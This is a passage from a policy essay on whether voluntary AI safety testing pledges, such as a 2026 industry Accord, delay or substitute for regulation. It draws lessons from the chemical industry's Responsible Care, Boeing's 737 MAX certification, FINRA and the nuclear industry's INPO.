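This is more than 100 only if 0.8V is more than 60, so V has to be more than 75. A programme worth 50 would look useful to anybody who considered only the testing, but it would leave the public with 80, which is 20 less than if the company had done nothing.

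The result depends heavily on how the programme changes the chance that a law passes. In the table, the programme's value to the public stays at 50 and only that chance varies.

| Situation | Company's expected cost | Public's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No programme, 50% chance of a law | 50 | 100 |
| Programme cuts the chance to 20% | 40 | 80 |
| Programme leaves the chance at 50% | 70 | 125 |
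| Programme raises the chance to 60% | 80 | 140 |

In the last two rows, the company loses money by volunteering, so it would need another reason to do so, and it may well have one. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions that cutting pollution may also cut costs. An AI developer likewise has its own reasons to want a friendly tester to find a flaw before an attacker does.

A company can also cut back a voluntary programme once the threat of legislation has passed. A chemical plant that has installed equipment to clean its exhaust gases will probably keep it, but a developer can quickly rewrite a safety promise. By mid-2026, all four of the largest developers had weakened their promise to stop if a model became too dangerous. If the programme in the example is worth 80 when legislators drop their bill but only 50 a year later, the public has made a bad bargain that looked good at the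 time.

Voluntary testing can also delay regulation. In Egorov and Harstad's model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), the possibility of self-regulation saves on administrative costs but leads to delays. AI companies can release several frontier models during a one-year delay.

### Do people ask for less regulation after a pledge?

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested the political part of the theory with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The Accord comes fairly close to full participation among American frontier developers, since OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all signed it.

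Other experiments found nearly the opposite. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports two studies of contested corporate practices, a category that includes cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. When companies announced a change in practice, public support for a law requiring that change could increase, though the effect depended on people's political views.

The two findings may be compatible. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary programme, while the 2019 studies concerned laws that would require what companies had already announced. A pledge might therefore help a law with the same requirements but hurt a stricter one. The first American state laws on frontier AI would fit that pattern, because they require developers to publish safety frameworks, as the companies had already promised to do, and don't include release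 bans. But lobbying also explains much of how those laws turned out. All these experiments measured attitudes, and a bill can fail even when most people want it.

### Voluntary schemes as a stage on the way to law

Sacks fought the May draft of Trump's executive order because he expected a voluntary review to become mandatory.

A good argument for this view is that legislators can't sensibly require a test before somebody knows how to run it. A voluntary period lets testers develop methods, train people and find out which duties are workable. Companies that already do the testing also have less reason to resist a law that requires it.

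Safety frameworks are the best example so far of a voluntary commitment becoming law. Anthropic published one in 2023, and about two years later California made them compulsory for the largest developers. New York and Illinois followed. These laws require developers to write and publish a framework, but they omit the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high, the commitment that could cost a developer the most.

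Federal policy has moved both toward and away from mandatory oversight. Biden imposed a reporting requirement on AI companies about three months after the voluntary White House pledges of 2023, but Trump revoked it. CAISI's testing agreements are still voluntary after more than two years.

A voluntary stage can build expertise only if somebody pays for the experts and keeps them. CAISI has less than a fifth of the money that the Institute for Progress thinks it needs. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, Kahn reports, and the administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because he had worked for Anthropic. METR has grown quickly on donations, so some expertise may develop outside government instead.

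Lawmakers can also skip the voluntary stage and allow time for preparation in the binding rule itself. Illinois passed its audit requirement in 2026 and set the first audits for 2028, although hardly anyone had audited a frontier developer before. Prospective auditors now have a better reason to train people, because they know they will have customers and don't have to hope that companies will keep inviting them.

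Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and scientific director of the safety non-profit LawZero, accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary tests. In Kahn's account, he criticised Hassabis's plan because it lacks "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones. A roadmap would presumably need a date or a measurable condition, and someone other than the developers to decide whether the condition has been met. The Illinois law has a date, while the Accord has only a sentence saying that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

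### What would show that a pledge killed a bill?

Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's AI safety bill on 29 September 2026, the day the companies signed the Accord. The timing mostly suggests that the pledge did not cause the bill to fail. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* on 16 September that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone. By the next day, the Senate had blocked another bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Everett and Gold's report that Cruz's talks with Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill appeared at 4:43 a.m. on 29 September, before the signing.

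The Senate procedure further weakens the case, because Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Cruz's objection therefore doesn't show whether the other 99 senators had changed their minds.

The dates don't completely rule out an effect from the companies' voluntary steps, because senators had seen several of them before the Accord. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised that month to slow down, and that OpenAI had also paused training of its strongest models. A senator who was already looking for a reason to wait could have used these steps as one.

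Better evidence would be a senator who withdrew support for a bill and cited the pledge as the reason. Company or White House documents showing that someone wrote or timed the pledge to stop a particular bill would prove intent, but not that the pledge worked. If bills requiring outside audits lost sponsors after the Accord, while bills on matters it doesn't cover (such as children's use of chatbots) kept theirs, the Accord would be a plausible cause. A roll-call vote would help a lot because it would record every senator's position.

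In August 2025, OpenAI openly tried to substitute voluntary agreements for a state law, but Governor Newsom signed SB 53 the next month. California legislators also introduced bills on independent oversight ten weeks after the Accord, so it has not deterred all of them from legislating.

Causation may also run in the opposite direction. Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may use voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition makes stronger ones impossible. On this view, the Accord exists because no law could pass.

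If a law has only a 5% chance of passing, the public can expect 0.05 × 200 = 10 without a programme. A programme worth 50 that leaves the chance at 5% raises this to 10 + (0.95 × 50) = 57.5, so even a weak pledge is much better than nothing. The company has little reason to volunteer just to prevent a law, since removing the risk entirely would save it 5 and the programme costs 20. If it volunteers anyway, it has some other reason, or the pledge costs it very little.

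Congress looked close to that position in September 2026, but the states did not. The president opposed mandatory testing, and the Senate couldn't agree on a text. A pledge could still harm the public by making it easier to pass federal preemption, which would remove existing state laws.

### The chemical industry's promise to do better

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it. Such codes have commonly appeared in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, according to Nash.

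Members chose their own targets. The pollution code, for instance, required ongoing reductions but did not specify their size. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no members for falling short.

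King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked by checking whether members improved faster than non-members. They used government data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. In 1990, 130 of the firms were in the programme, and in 1996, 160 were. They added up each facility's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of its size and product type.

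In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which compared each firm with itself over time, found no significant difference, but few firms joined or left during the period, which made a difference hard to detect. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to be members.

King and Lenox caution that members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more fully than non-members did, and may have progressed more slowly because they had already made the easy improvements. It is safer to conclude that membership brought no visible benefit than that it did harm.

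The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. This fits Maxwell and colleagues' finding that firms emitted less when regulation seemed more likely. Outside pressure may have made companies cleaner whether or not they had joined the programme. If so, a pledge that reduces that pressure could remove the reason companies were improving.

Responsible Care and AI safety frameworks both came from companies that the public distrusted, and both let each company set its own targets. They also share three weaknesses discussed in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). A poor performer can join to improve its image (adverse selection), a member can sign and then not do the work (moral hazard), and a company can stay out and still benefit when the industry's reputation improves (free riding).

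The two cases also differ greatly. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so they can watch one another more closely than 1,500 chemical firms could. The Accord calls for an external auditor, which Responsible Care originally lacked. But King and Lenox could measure the programme's failure only because a binding federal rule made facilities, members or not, report their emissions every year. No comparable public record exists for AI models, and California's confidential incident reports are only a small start.

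By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform. So a weak voluntary scheme can improve, but it helped that outsiders had the data to show this one wasn't working.

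### Boeing's employees check Boeing's aircraft

Certification of Boeing's aircraft was never voluntary, so the case tests how much a regulator with a veto can leave to the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design but has too few specialists to examine everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees make many of the safety findings on its behalf.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave it wrong data. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know how much it had changed. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

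A 2020 House committee investigation also described pressure on the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Congress tightened the system in December 2020, partly by requiring the FAA to approve these employees individually.

Some of this could easily happen with AI. Most of the expertise is inside the companies, competing products add pressure to move quickly, as Airbus's did for Boeing, and a model may change after outsiders have tested it. Unlike CAISI, the FAA had a veto, but it still approved the aircraft because it didn't have the right information.

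AI testers such as METR and UK AISI have an advantage over Boeing's checkers because the developer doesn't employ them. But aviation had settled test methods and decades of accident data, and flying became much safer during the years in which the FAA delegated checks to manufacturers. The 737 MAX is therefore evidence against careless delegation, not all delegation. The FAA could also ground the aircraft after the second crash. Other countries did so first, but the FAA kept it out of service in the United States for 20 months. An invited AI tester can neither stop a launch nor withdraw a model after an accident.

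### What FINRA's record suggests

Hassabis modelled his proposal on FINRA, an industry-funded body. FINRA writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses people who sell securities and settles disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). A firm that deals in securities with the American public generally has to join, and FINRA can fine or expel it.

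Critics say FINRA is too gentle with the companies that pay for it. Its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, says that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply fully. Kahn also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to warn investors by labelling high-risk brokerages "restricted". In the first year FINRA labelled none, while SLCG counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases and used only public information, so its count is open to dispute, but the absence of any labels may still mean that FINRA was not looking very hard.

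An AI version of FINRA would have the same conflict over money, perhaps a worse one. FINRA has thousands of members and can easily withstand losing one, but a body that depends on five or six developers would be in serious trouble if the largest stopped paying or stopped supplying models. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public members' own interests can shift over time and pull the board away from public priorities. They propose paying for the standards with money from outside the industry, and tying each developer's funding and model access together for several years so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either.

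Other differences would make the job harder than FINRA's. Testing AI models could produce national-security secrets, which examining stockbrokers has never done, and a body with early access to every frontier model would become a major target for spies. AI models also change, and there is no agreed way to measure their dangers, whereas a broker's accounts mean roughly the same thing from one month to the next. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest certifying a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model.

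Setting up a self-regulatory organisation for AI is also legally awkward. Kahn notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, is the only federal agency with a law that expressly lets it delegate powers to such an organisation. This may be why the White House proposal would have put the AI body under the SEC, even though the SEC's experience is in financial markets, not biological weapons or computer security.

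### Where voluntary checks have worked

The nuclear industry's scheme has the best record of those discussed here. American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied it, concluded that it was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox use his work to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. It had fewer members, and regulation limited the competition among them. Above all, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could act if a company ignored INPO. INPO twice sent its own assessment to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

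King later gave a similar account of effective schemes, published by the Tuck School of Business. These schemes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government action to discipline members. They evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and have a way to update their rules as circumstances change.

The conditions under which voluntary testing has worked are thus fairly demanding:

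- A public authority can act on what the testers find.
- The testers can measure results as well as read plans.
- The important companies all take part, and none gains much by doing less than the others.
- The tester and the company want the same thing, or the repair is cheap.

The last condition explains most of the success of AI testing so far, because much of that testing has consisted of finding security flaws that developers were glad to repair. Such testing can work without the other three conditions, but they matter more when a finding would do more harm to the developer's interests.

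Frontier AI has few companies, like the nuclear industry INPO inspected, but AI companies compete much harder than the power companies did. Europe comes closest to having a public authority to support testers, because the AI Office can make developers explain what they did about their evaluators' advice.

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could take a model off the market within days. But the threat of federal action disciplined nuclear companies because a plant that did well in INPO's inspections had less to fear from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Anthropic got no such protection from letting government testers attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Developers will have a stronger reason to take testing seriously if officials publish the tests a model must pass and leave alone the models that pass them.
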